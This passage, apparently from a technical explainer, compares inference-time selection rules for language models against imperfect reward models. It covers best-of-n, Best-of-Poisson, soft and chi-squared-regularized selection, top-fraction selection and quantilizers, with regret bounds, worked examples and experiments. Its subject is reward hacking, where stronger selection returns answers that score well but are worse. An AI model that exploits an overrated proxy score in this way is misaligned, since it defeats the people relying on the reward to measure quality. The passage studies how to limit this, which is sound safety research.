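Near-optimality in the table above concerns proxy reward per nat of divergence, not true reward. Once Best-of-Poisson has drawn a particular n, it behaves exactly like best-of-n, and its expected true reward is V(n). Overall, its expected true reward is therefore a weighted average:

Σ_n P(n)·V(n)

Best-of-Poisson averages the expected true reward of best-of-n over random values of n, so it cannot exceed the reward of best-of-n at the best fixed n. This holds for any calibration curve and any distribution of n, as long as n is chosen independently of the answers and their scores. With quantile scores, the same limit applies to the tilted distribution, because drawing n from a zero-truncated Poisson distribution produces that distribution exactly.

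The best settings in the five-percent example bear this out:

| Rule | Best setting | Average number of answers | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 4 | 0.619 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.596 |
| Tilted distribution | λ = 4.6 | 4.65, with redrawn Poisson n | 0.590 |

Both random rules sometimes draw only one answer, where V is 0.45, and sometimes draw nine or more, where V has fallen to 0.54 or below. They also get less proxy reward per sample than a fixed sample count does. With μ = 3.5, Best-of-Poisson generates 4.5 answers on average and reaches a mean quantile of 0.793, while best-of-4 reaches 0.80.

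What Best-of-Poisson does offer is a continuous setting. Best-of-n jumps from a divergence of 0 at n = 1 to 0.19 at n = 2, and no value of n gives anything in between. With Best-of-Poisson, a developer can choose μ to meet any limit on the divergence almost optimally. Because the tilted distribution is also the solution of the usual alignment training objective, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using Best-of-Poisson to imitate training at different strengths without having to train a new model for each. If μ is to be tuned for true reward, they give the condition

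E[ Q(u)·(u − 1 + u/(1 + μu)) ] = 0

where the expectation is over the quantiles that Best-of-Poisson selects.

The averaging argument does not cover soft best-of-n with a finite n, because soft selection can return a candidate other than the top one. In the five-percent example with four candidates and λ = 20, this gives soft selection a slightly higher expected true reward, about 0.624 compared with 0.619 for hard selection. The gain comes from sets where the top candidate is just above the 95th percentile and the next is just below it. Their scores are nearly equal, so soft selection returns the lower-scoring candidate, which is the good answer, almost half of the time. When both candidates are below the 95th percentile, soft selection slightly lowers expected true reward.

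### Experiments with tuned λ and μ

Khalaf and colleagues tested both methods on the Reddit summaries with a planted defect. For soft best-of-n, they tried 150 values of λ between 0 and 20 at each n up to 1,000. For Best-of-Poisson, they tried 250 values of μ up to 50. As μ increased, the true reward of Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell, as it did for best-of-n.

Soft selection with a tuned λ avoided much of the fall in true reward, measured as how often the selected summary clearly beat a random one. When the defect affected the top 5% of summaries, soft selection's true reward was about 10% higher than best-of-n's from around n = 50 onwards.

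The comparison favors soft selection because its λ was tuned, while best-of-n had to use the same large n. In the five-percent example, soft selection at n = 50 does far better than best-of-50, but best-of-4 beats both with less than a tenth of the samples. A developer who already has 50 candidates can reproduce best-of-4 by looking only at the first four. The 10% gain is good evidence that tuning λ can compensate for an n that is too large, but it doesn't show that tuning λ is better than tuning n.

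The experiment with 32 trained proxies gave similar results. With a suitable λ, soft selection kept true reward near its peak at large n. For proxies that reduced true reward from the second sample onwards, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model. Khalaf and colleagues do not report how much tuned soft selection outperformed tuned best-of-n on new prompts.

Aminian and colleagues compared a strong reward model, ArmoRM (8 billion parameters), with a weak one, Beaver (7 billion). OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, answered prompts from AttaQ, a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o judged how harmless the selected answers were, and its judgments served as the true reward. With the weak reward model, performance declined at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

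The scores in that experiment are less reliable because the judging prompt contradicts itself. It defines a scale from 0 (harmful) to 2 (safe), but then asks for an answer of "1, 2, or 3". GPT-4o may have interpreted this differently from one answer to the next.

The best λ also depends on the type of verifier error. Soft selection brought modest gains in the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, but no single λ both maximized safe completions and minimized violations for every type of error. A λ tuned for one reward model or task may therefore make selection too sharp or too soft for another.

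## Chi-squared-regularized selection

Soft best-of-n weights each answer by an exponential of its score, so a rare answer with an inflated score can dominate the selection. Chi-squared-regularized selection uses a weight that grows only linearly with the score. Huang and colleagues introduced it in the InferenceTimePessimism algorithm and proved that its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the lowest any rule can achieve. They also proved regret bounds for best-of-n.

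### Squared error and coverage

The analysis considers one prompt at a time and describes the reward model by its mean squared error on the reference model's answers:

ε² = E_ref[(s(y) − r(y))²]

Here s(y) is the proxy reward of answer y, and r(y) is its true reward. Both lie between 0 and a maximum R, which is 1 in the examples below. The second quantity is the coverage coefficient C, the average ratio of the comparator's probability to the reference model's.

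An ε of 0.01 is very demanding. Suppose correct answers have true reward 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reward model gives every correct answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.1. It never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, yet its ε is 0.1. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) objects to squared error because multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes ε² but not the answer that best-of-n selects. Any bound for best-of-n in terms of ε therefore also holds with the smallest ε that an increasing transformation of the scores can achieve.

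### A limit for every selection rule

Regret can be large even when ε is small, because the errors may be concentrated on the answers with the highest true reward. For example, the reference model's answers might fall into C equally likely groups and all receive the same score. If that score is exact in every group but one, where the true reward is higher by Δ, the mean squared error is Δ²/C, so Δ can be as large as ε√C.

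The scores don't reveal which group is better. Whatever rule is used, it returns answers from at least one of the groups with probability 1/C or less. If that group is the better one, a comparator that always picks from it beats the rule by at least

ε√C · (1 − 1/C)

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.028. Drawing more samples doesn't help.

Huang and colleagues prove more generally that for any reference model, any selection rule and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case with a regret of at least ¼·√(C·ε²). This lower bound applies to rules that use only the scores and the reference model's probabilities. A rule that also uses labelled answers can do better, as selection by the estimated calibration curve does in the five-percent example.

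### The regret bound for best-of-n

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most

C/n + ε√n

once n is somewhat larger than C. The first term is the cost of having too few candidates. Some of the comparator's answers may be rare under the reference model, and a small pool may contain nothing as good. The second term is the cost of errors in the scores, which grows with n because a larger pool is more likely to include a rare, badly overrated answer.

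The proof compares best-of-n with a hypothetical rule that imitates the comparator by picking from the same n candidates. Best-of-n always returns an answer that scores at least as high as the rule's, so its true reward can fall below the comparator's only if the imitation is imperfect or the scores of the selected answers are wrong. Imperfect imitation contributes about C/n to the shortfall. Score errors contribute at most about ε√C for the rule's answers and ε√n for best-of-n's, and the second bound is larger when n exceeds C.

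A simple case shows that a loss of order ε√n can occur. Suppose the reference model writes a certain answer with probability 1/(2n), and the reward model gives it the highest score although its true reward is ε√n lower than that score. This adds only ε²/2 to the mean squared error, but best-of-n returns the answer at least 39% of the time, the probability that it appears among n draws. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the answer is overrated by 0.32, and the average loss is at least 0.12. The loss can't be detected from the proxy reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the selected answer's chance of outscoring a random one still rises as n/(n+1) while the regret grows.

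For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are:

| n | C/n | ε√n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.545 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.271 |
| 159 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.326 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.001 |

To find the best n, set the derivative of the sum to zero:

−C/n² + ε/(2√n) = 0, so n = (2C/ε)^(2/3)

This is 159 in the example. Substituting it back gives a regret of about 1.9·(C·ε²)^(1/3). This bound has a minimum in n, whereas the bound of Aminian and colleagues in the previous section keeps falling as n grows. The best n increases as the reward model improves.

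At the best n, the bound for best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for all rules is proportional to ε. If the reward model's error ε falls to a tenth of its value, the limit also falls to a tenth, but the best-of-n bound falls only to about a fifth.

### Whether best-of-n can do better

A tighter proof could not improve the ε^(2/3) rate, because for every n, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which best-of-n has regret of at least that order, up to logarithms, even with good coverage. If n is well below ε^(−2/3), the pool is too small for any selection rule to match the comparator. If n is larger, the regret comes from an overrated answer with probability of order 1/n.

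However, the difficult case may differ for each n. The result shows that no n calculated from C and ε alone can guarantee a better rate. An n tuned on labelled answers might still do better, because the labels contain information about the particular problem that C and ε leave out.

Best-of-n also has a better guarantee if no single answer is very much more likely under the comparator than under the reference model. Let C_max be the largest ratio between the two probabilities, rather than the average. The risk of having too few candidates then falls exponentially, and the bound becomes

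exp(−n/C_max) + ε√n

With C_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, choosing n = 46 gives a regret of 0.078, compared with 0.189 before. In general, n should be about C_max·log(1/ε), which makes the regret of order ε√C_max, up to a logarithmic factor.

On tasks where answers are either correct or incorrect, C and C_max can be equal. If 10% of the reference model's answers are correct, a comparator that picks a random correct answer is ten times as likely as the reference model to give each of them. Both coefficients are 10, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

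The two coefficients can differ enormously when quality has a long tail. Suppose the reference model writes the i-th answer on an infinite list with probability 3/4^i. The comparator writes the i-th answer with probability 1/2^i for the first twenty, and splits the remaining probability among the later answers in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model. C is then about 8, but C_max is about a million. Huang and colleagues expect C_max to be much larger than C for language models in general, because their probabilities are exponential functions of internal scores.

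### How InferenceTimePessimism selects

In best-of-n, one number controls both how many candidates there are and how strongly the rule trusts the scores. InferenceTimePessimism uses n for the first and a separate setting, β, for the second. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − c)/β), with the threshold c chosen so that the n weights average 1.
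3. Go through random answers from the reference model one at a time. Accept each with probability weight/M, where M = (R − c)/β is the weight of an answer with the highest possible score, and return the first accepted answer. If none of n answers is accepted, return one more random answer.

The third step is called rejection sampling. The theoretical version draws new answers for it, but the experiments reused those from the first step.

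The threshold is easy to compute. If the k highest-scoring candidates have positive weights, these weights sum to n when

c = (sum of the k highest scores − nβ)/k

To find the threshold c, we start with k = n and lower k until c is at or above every excluded score and below every included one. If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and β = 0.2, the formula gives c = 0.4 for k = 4. This is above the lowest score, so that answer must be excluded. For k = 3, c = (2.2 − 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.467, which meets both conditions. With β = 0.05, only the top two answers stay above the threshold, and c = 0.75.

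If the reference model wrote these four answers equally often, the target probabilities would be a quarter of the weights:

| Score | Weight, β = 0.2 | Probability | Weight, β = 0.05 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.75 |

A smaller β makes selection sharper but increases the number of rejected answers. Rejection sampling needs M draws on average, which is 2.67 for β = 0.2 and 5 for β = 0.05.

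The weight depends only on the score, so applying the rule doesn't require the answer's probability under the reference model. The rule limits the influence of rare answers by limiting every weight. Since the weights average 1, c is at least the average score minus β, so no weight can exceed 1 + R/β. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes this linear weighting as a pessimistic strategy designed to reduce reward hacking.

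### Why chi-squared divergence limits the damage

The linear weights come from an optimization problem. Let w(y) be the ratio of a selection rule's probability for answer y to the reference model's. The chi-squared divergence is half the average squared distance of this ratio from 1:

D = ½·E_ref[(w − 1)²] = ½·(E_ref[w²] − 1)

InferenceTimePessimism aims for the distribution with the highest average score minus β·D. Finding it means maximizing w·s − (β/2)·w² for each answer, with the ratios constrained to average 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives s − βw − c = 0, where the constant c is chosen to satisfy that constraint. So w = (s − c)/β, or zero where this would be negative.

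Squared ratios matter because they determine how much harm squared errors can do. On average, a rule's selected answers are overrated by E_ref[w·(s − r)]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

E_ref[w·(s − r)] ≤ √(E_ref[w²] · E_ref[(s − r)²]) = ε·√(C_p)

where C_p = E_ref[w²] = 1 + 2D is the coverage coefficient of the rule's own distribution. For best-of-n, w is at most n and C_p is n²/(2n − 1) when there are no ties, which is about n/2 for large n. This is where the term ε√n comes from.

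The inequality also explains the "pessimism" in the name. A rule's true reward is at least its average score minus ε√C_p. Since ab is never more than (a² + b²)/2,

ε√C_p ≤ (β/2)·C_p + ε²/(2β)

and therefore

true reward ≥ average score − (β/2)·C_p − ε²/(2β)

The chi-squared distribution maximizes the right-hand side, so it chooses the distribution with the best guaranteed true reward instead of the best score.

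Its regret bound follows in two steps. The right-hand side must be at least as large for the chi-squared distribution as for the comparator, whose coverage coefficient is C. The comparator's average score, in turn, is at most ε√C below its true reward. Together these give

regret ≤ ε√C + (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β)

The second term is the regret added by regularizing when the scores are right, and the third is the regret that remains from relying on the scores when they are wrong. Setting β = ε/√C makes these two terms equal and gives a regret of at most 2ε√C, which matches the lower bound for all selection rules up to a constant factor.

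For C = 10, the bounds compare as follows. The best-of-n figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only the rates are strictly comparable:

| ε | ε√C | Best-of-n at its best n | Chi-squared at its best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.88 (n = 34) | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.19 (n = 159) | 0.063 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.041 (n = 737) | 0.0063 |

With a crude reward model the difference is small. It becomes large only when the reward model is very accurate.

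This derivation assumes the exact threshold and unlimited sampling. With finite n, the algorithm must estimate c, and rejection sampling may reject every sample. Huang and colleagues show that both problems add only constant factors once n is about R/β times a logarithm. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, R/β is 316 before the logarithm, about twice the 159 samples for best-of-n. They also prove that any rule needs at least about 1/ε samples to reach a regret of order ε in general, so this sample count is close to the minimum.

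### Why KL regularization has no such guarantee

Replacing the chi-squared divergence with the KL divergence gives the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio w, so it hardly penalizes an enormous ratio on a very rare answer.

Suppose the reference model writes one kind of worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model gives it a score of 1. Every other answer is worth 0.5 and scores 0.5. The mean squared error is one in a million, so ε = 0.001. Now consider a distribution that returns the worthless kind 10% of the time:

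| Distribution | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless answer 10% of the time | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| Best-of-7 | 1.09 | 1.4 |

The first distribution has a slightly smaller KL divergence from the reference model than best-of-7 does, but its chi-squared divergence shows that it makes one kind of answer 100,000 times as likely as under the reference model.

At λ = 23 (β = 0.043), the tilted distribution returns the worthless kind of response 10% of the time. At the same β, the chi-squared distribution returns it about once in 80,000 selections.

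In this example, a smaller λ would solve the problem. But *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) showed that KL regularization can be too weak to prevent such overfitting. In some cases no λ achieves a regret of order ε√C. The paper replaces KL with chi-squared regularization in Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. InferenceTimePessimism applies the same idea to selection, without changing the model's weights.

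Rejection sampling also needs many more samples under KL regularization than under chi-squared regularization. In the worst case, the largest density ratio between the tilted and base distributions is about exp(R/β), and the number of samples has to grow with it. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 500 million samples, while the largest chi-squared weight is at most 21.

### What "scaling-monotonic" means

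Huang and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism "scaling-monotonic", meaning that for a fixed β, its regret stays below the same bound for every sufficiently large n. Best-of-n has no such bound because the term ε√n keeps growing with n.

True reward can still fall as n grows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may happen if the algorithm does better than its bound at small n. In the five-percent example, with the score quantile as the proxy reward and β = 0.005, rejection sampling usually accepts none of the candidates when there are only four. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues returned the highest-scoring candidate when this happened, which here gives an expected true reward of about 0.62. As n grows, the rule approaches the exact chi-squared distribution for this β, and expected true reward falls to 0.23, well below the 0.45 of a random answer. The guarantee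 still holds, but only because the bound at such a small β is far above 1 and excludes nothing.

The property is useful only if β is large enough given the reward model's errors. A developer who has found such a β can increase n as far as the budget allows, whereas with best-of-n they have to stop at the n where true reward peaks, even if the budget allows more samples.

### The five-percent example

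With quantile scores and unlimited n, the threshold for β up to 0.5 is c = 1 − √(2β). The density of the selected quantile is zero below c and rises in a straight line above it:

f(u) = 2(u − c)/(1 − c)²

The expected true reward is the integral of u·f(u) from c to 0.95:

| β | Threshold c | Share of selections from the top 5% | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 0.572 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 15% | 0.641 |
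| 0.13 | 0.49 | 19% | 0.648 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 29% | 0.610 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 44% | 0.506 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 75% | 0.233 |

True reward rises and then falls as β decreases, just as it does when n increases in best-of-n. It peaks at 0.648 when β is near 0.13, higher than the 0.619 of best-of-4 and the 0.590 of the best tilted distribution.

The previous section showed that choosing n at random cannot beat the best fixed n. The chi-squared distribution cannot beat it either when β is 0.5 or more, because its density is then a mixture of those for best-of-1 and best-of-2. For smaller β, it never selects an answer below quantile c. No mixture of best-of-n distributions can exclude those answers completely, because best-of-n occasionally returns a poor answer at any n. Excluding them lets the chi-squared rule put more weight on the good answers between quantiles c and 0.95.

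The weight still increases with the score, so the worthless top 5% get the largest weights. This keeps the result far below the 0.93 that selection by the calibration curve achieves with 50 candidates.

The theoretical choice of β is not the best one here. The reward model's mean squared error is 0.0475, so ε is 0.22. For the comparator that picks between the 90th and 95th percentiles, C is 20, and the formula ε/√C gives β = 0.049. This β yields a true reward of 0.61, slightly less than that of best-of-4. The guarantee is also uninformative, because 2ε√C is 1.95 and true reward cannot exceed 1.

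### Choosing β in practice

The formula for β requires C and ε, which developers usually do not know and which differ between prompts. They can instead tune β on labelled answers, as they would tune n or λ.

Like the best λ, the best β depends on the scale of the scores, so a value tuned for one reward model is unlikely to suit another with a different scale. The guarantee also assumes that scores and true rewards share a scale, but many reward models produce scores with no fixed range, so a developer would have to rescale the scores before using the formula.

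### The experiments

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU. They drew about 20,000 answers per prompt and ran both rules on 50 random subsets. Four reward models with 1.4 to about 8 billion parameters scored the answers.

With OASST, the smallest and weakest of the reward models, the accuracy of best-of-n on GSM8K rose and then fell as n increased. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism with a tuned β kept rising. The table shows results for GSM8K, with best-of-n at n = 8,192 first and InferenceTimePessimism second. The figures are relative changes from the reference model's accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%:

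| Reference model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% / 0.9% | 4.1% / 5.6% | 12.1% / 12.0% | 13.1% / 12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% / 0.3% | 1.2% / 1.3% | 5.7% / 5.4% | 5.9% / 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1% / 4.2% | 22.5% / 25.4% | 58.3% / 57.3% | 63.7% / 53.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4% / 5.2% | 11.5% / 14.4% | 27.4% / 27.5% | 30.5% / 29.7% |

InferenceTimePessimism avoided the losses with OASST in all four cases. It produced small gains instead, though for the two Phi models these were within one standard error of zero. With the two strongest reward models, most results were nearly tied, but best-of-n did much better for Mistral 7B with ArmoRM. The standard errors there are about 1.8 points, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

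The results on MATH were similar. With Mistral 7B and OASST, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 20% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 10%. With ArmoRM, best-of-n raised accuracy by 102% and InferenceTimePessimism by 91%. On MMLU, the standard errors were between 5 and 11 points, too large to separate the rules in most cases.

The comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A smaller n would have avoided at least part of the loss with OASST, and n = 1 would have avoided all of it. Huang and colleagues report that the two rules perform similarly when n is properly tuned. Sriraman and Block conclude from the same results that tuned best-of-n mostly did better, either because it was more accurate or because it needed fewer samples.

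It is a little surprising that InferenceTimePessimism could lose with a tuned β, since a small enough β should make it behave like best-of-n. The values tested may not have been small enough. In the comparison at n = 8,192, rejection sampling accepted an answer every time, so the algorithm never fell back on the highest-scoring candidate.

Huang and colleagues attribute the near-ties to the tasks, where every answer was either correct or incorrect. In that case C and C_max coincide, and best-of-n is nearly optimal in theory. They expect a larger difference when the true reward covers more than the final answer, such as whether every step of a proof is correct, but they did not test this. They ran a small test with graded quality on 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to separate the two rules.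 The experiments therefore show that the method can prevent a fall in true reward, but they don't confirm the advantage over a well-tuned n that the theory predicts.

The choice of β mattered less than the choice of n. With answers from Mistral 7B, a range of β values reduced the fall in accuracy, although avoiding it completely usually required tuning. Some small values of β produced a dip in accuracy at small n, because rejection sampling often accepted none of the answers and the algorithm fell back on best-of-n.

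Pessimism can also be unnecessary. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues plotted ArmoRM's scores for all of Gemma 2 2B's answers. The highest-scoring correct answer beat every incorrect one, so a large enough n always led to a correct answer. They concede that their rule may be too conservative in such cases, and *From Curiosity to Caution* makes the same criticism. Sriraman and Block argue that the rule's theoretical advantage over best-of-n disappears when win rate replaces expected true reward as the measure of success.

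## Choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction

The case against best-of-n in the previous section depends on measuring success by expected true reward and the reward model's accuracy by squared error. In March 2026, Sriraman and Block replaced both with measures based on comparing pairs of answers. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. They also proposed a new rule that draws n answers and returns one at random from the top-scoring fraction. Its regret bound does not get worse as n grows.

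### Win rate and pairwise error

The win rate is the probability that the selected answer y beats an answer y′ drawn from the reference model, with ties counting half:

W = P(r(y) > r(y′)) + ½·P(r(y) = r(y′))

Here r is the true reward. A random answer has a win rate of 0.5, and regret is now the comparator's win rate minus the rule's.

Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's accuracy by drawing two answers from the reference model and comparing their order by score with their order by true reward. The pairwise error ε_pw is the average disagreement, where a reversed order counts as 1 and a tie in only one of the two orders counts as ½. In the five-percent example, ε_pw is 0.096, and nearly all of it comes from pairs with one answer in the top 5%.

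Unlike squared error, these two measures don't depend on the scale of the scores. They also fit the way developers train reward models. People usually say which of two answers they prefer, and developers convert these choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards. The number of comparisons needed to learn the rewards this way can grow exponentially with the largest reward. Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical true reward exists when people supply only comparisons. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) independently argues that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone.

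However, win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the best 1% of answers are worth at least 0.99 and all others at most 0.01. The reward model ranks everything correctly except the top 2%, which it puts in random order, so its ε_pw is only 0.0002. A rule that picks from this top 2% has a win rate of 0.99, against 0.995 for a comparator that picks from the best 1%, but only about half the comparator's expected true reward. Sriraman and Block prove that with unbounded rewards, regret in expected reward can be arbitrarily large even when ε_pw is close to zero. Expected reward is the better measure if some answers are much more harmful than others.

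Pairwise error is also a poor measure for correct-or-incorrect tasks unless the scores take only two values. Suppose 10% of answers are correct and the reward model scores all of them above the wrong ones, but gives every answer a different score. Then 82% of pairs tie in true reward but not in score, so ε_pw is 0.41 despite the perfect ranking.

### Why a tuned n is nearly optimal

The bound for best-of-n depends on how much a selection rule can raise the probability of any answer. If no answer becomes more than B times as likely as under the reference model, disagreements between score and true reward occur at most B times as often under the rule as under the reference model. Judging the rule's answers by score instead of true reward then changes its win rate by at most B·ε_pw, where B is n for best-of-n.

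The comparator may raise some probabilities further than any such limit. Let w(y) be the ratio of its probability for an answer to the reference model's. The part that exceeds a limit M is

E_M = E_ref[max(0, w(y) − M)]

A comparator that picks at random from 5% of the reference model's answers has a ratio of 20 on those answers, so E_10 is 0.5 and E_20 is 0. Collecting the terms in Sriraman and Block's proof gives, for any M,

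regret ≤ E_M + (M + n)·ε_pw + ½·e^(−n/M)

E_M is the loss from limiting the comparator's ratio to M. The exponential is the risk that n samples are too few to imitate the limited comparator. The middle term covers errors in the scores of the comparator's answers and of those that best-of-n selects. Setting M = n/log(1/ε_pw) leaves, up to constants,

n·ε_pw + E_M

Sriraman and Block state the first term with an extra factor of log(1/ε_pw) that their proof does not need. For a comparator whose ratio never exceeds 10 and a reward model with ε_pw = 0.001, the full bound reaches its minimum of 0.059 at n = 39. At n = 1,000 it is above 1, so it is uninformative.

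They also prove that no selection rule can do much better. For any rule, there is a case in which its regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M·ε_pw + E_M over all M. The construction uses a reward model that gives every answer the same score. Whatever the rule, some set of answers has probability 0.1% under the reference model and at most 0.2% under the rule. If these are the only good answers, ε_pw is at most 0.001. A comparator that makes them 100 times as likely as the reference model does returns one 10% of the time, compared with at most 0.2% for the rule. The rule's regret is half the difference, or at least 0.049. With the best n, the upper bound on regret for best-of-n is only a logarithmic factor above this general lower bound.

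This does not contradict the finding by Huang and colleagues that best-of-n can be suboptimal, because they measured expected reward and squared error. The harm from squared error is proportional to the root of the average squared ratio, as the previous section showed, while the harm from pairwise error is proportional to the largest ratio, which best-of-n limits to n. Neither error measure bounds the other. Multiplying perfect scores by 100 creates a large squared error but no pairwise error. Tiny random errors can reorder answers that are almost equally good, which adds pairwise error but hardly any squared error.

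### Drawing from the top 1/M

Best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. The remedy is to choose a number M, draw n answers, and return one at random from the n/M (rounded up) with the highest scores. With M = 10 and n = 200, the rule picks at random from the top 20. If n is M or less, only one answer qualifies, so the rule is the same as ordinary best-of-n.

Let k be the number of answers that qualify. The rule returns each of the n candidates with probability at most 1/k, so for any set A of answers

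P(returned answer is in A) ≤ (1/k)·E[number of candidates in A] = (n/k)·P_ref(A) ≤ M·P_ref(A)

A larger pool contains more overrated answers, but the rule also picks among more candidates, so each one is less likely to be returned. Best-of-n always returns the single top-scoring answer, which can make an answer up to n times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the reference model writes a particular bad answer once in 10,000 times and the reward model scores it above everything else, best-of-1,000 returns it 9.5% of the time. Picking at random from the top tenth returns it at most 0.1% of the time, for any n that is a multiple of ten.

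The factor n in the regret bound therefore becomes M:

regret ≤ E_M + 2M·ε_pw + 1/(n+1)

The last term accounts for estimating the top fraction from n samples. In the example with ε_pw = 0.001 and M = 10, the bound falls to 0.021 at n = 1,000.

The 1/(n+1) term is valid only if no two answers have the same score. Sriraman and Block break ties at random, but their proof does not account for the fact that the selected answers tend to be the ones that won the tie-break. Suppose 1% of answers are correct, and the reward model scores them 1 and all others 0. With M = 100 and n = 1,000, the rule picks among ten answers, but the 1,000 samples often include fewer than ten correct ones. The regret is 0.062, about 60 times 1/(n+1), and it shrinks only like √(M/n). The term also conflicts with their own lower bound on sample counts. They prove that in a case of this kind any rule needs at least 390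 samples to bring regret down to 0.01, but the 1/(n+1) term implies that about 100 would be enough.

Developers often measure win rate against a strong outside model instead of the reference model. Sriraman and Block extend the guarantee to this case, but with the terms in ε_pw and E_M multiplied by L, the largest ratio of the outside model's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The sampling term becomes √(M/n), because the outside model's answers may cluster around the score where the top fraction begins. For long answers from two different models, L is probably enormous.

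### Comparison with the chi-squared rule

With unlimited samples, the rule picks uniformly from the top 1/M of the reference model's answers. This distribution maximizes the average score minus R·E_M, where R is the highest possible score and E_M now measures the rule's own excess over the limit. Because of the penalty, raising any ratio above M gains nothing, so the best distribution gives the highest-scoring answers a ratio of exactly M until their probabilities sum to 1. The chi-squared rule also excludes answers below a threshold, but above it, an answer's weight keeps growing with its score.

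Sriraman and Block use this difference to show that the chi-squared rule can have many times the regret of theirs, even at its best β. Their construction has three kinds of answer, for example:

| Kind of answer | Share of the reference model's answers | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

The comparator always returns a good answer. With the best setting for each rule, and unlimited samples for the top-fraction and chi-squared rules, the results are:

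| Rule | Overrated answers returned | Win-rate regret |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.0% | 0.0095 |
| Best-of-38 | 3.7% | 0.045 |
| Chi-squared | 9.2% | 0.087 |

The chi-squared rule does badly because the overrated answer's score is ten times the good answer's. Replacing the scores with their average quantiles, which are 0.45, 0.95 and nearly 1, removes most of the gap and brings the rule's regret to 0.0104. The example is therefore mainly a warning against using raw scores whose scale means little.

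### The same rule as a quantilizer

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed picking at random from a top fraction as a safer way for AI systems to choose actions, and called such a system a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The limiting rule of Sriraman and Block is a quantilizer with the reference model as the base distribution, the score as the utility, and q = 1/M.

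Taylor's aim was to limit costs that the utility function leaves out. If every action has some non-negative hidden cost, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q)·(expected cost of the base distribution)

This follows from the density-ratio argument, since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Picking from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015). Unlike a bound on win rate, this one accounts for the size of the harm.

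Taylor also proved that quantilizers achieve the highest expected utility of any rule with the same cost guarantee. The hidden cost might all fall on the action whose probability a rule raises by the largest factor, so the guarantee depends only on that factor. For a given limit on the factor, a rule gets the most utility by raising the probabilities of the best actions to the limit, starting with the highest-utility action, until no probability is left to assign.

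Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result as a guarantee on true reward. Suppose the score never underrates an answer and overrates the reference model's answers by κ on average. Then

expected true reward ≥ average score of the selected answers − M·κ

If the score can also underrate answers by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further (M − 1)·c.

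MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the density ratios can multiply. Ten successive choices from the top third can make a sequence of actions up to 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For tasks like the robot experiments, where an episode can contain 40 selections, the bound is useless unless one selection covers the whole episode.

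### The five-percent example

With quantile scores and unlimited samples, the rule picks u uniformly between 1 − 1/M and 1. For M up to 20, its expected true reward is

M·∫_(1−1/M)^0.95 u du = 1 − 0.04875M − 1/(2M)

Carey's guarantee gives the same expression. The average score of the selected answers is 1 − 1/(2M), and κ is 0.04875 because only the worthless top 5% of answers are overrated. The guarantee holds with equality because every overrated answer is one that the rule makes M times as likely.

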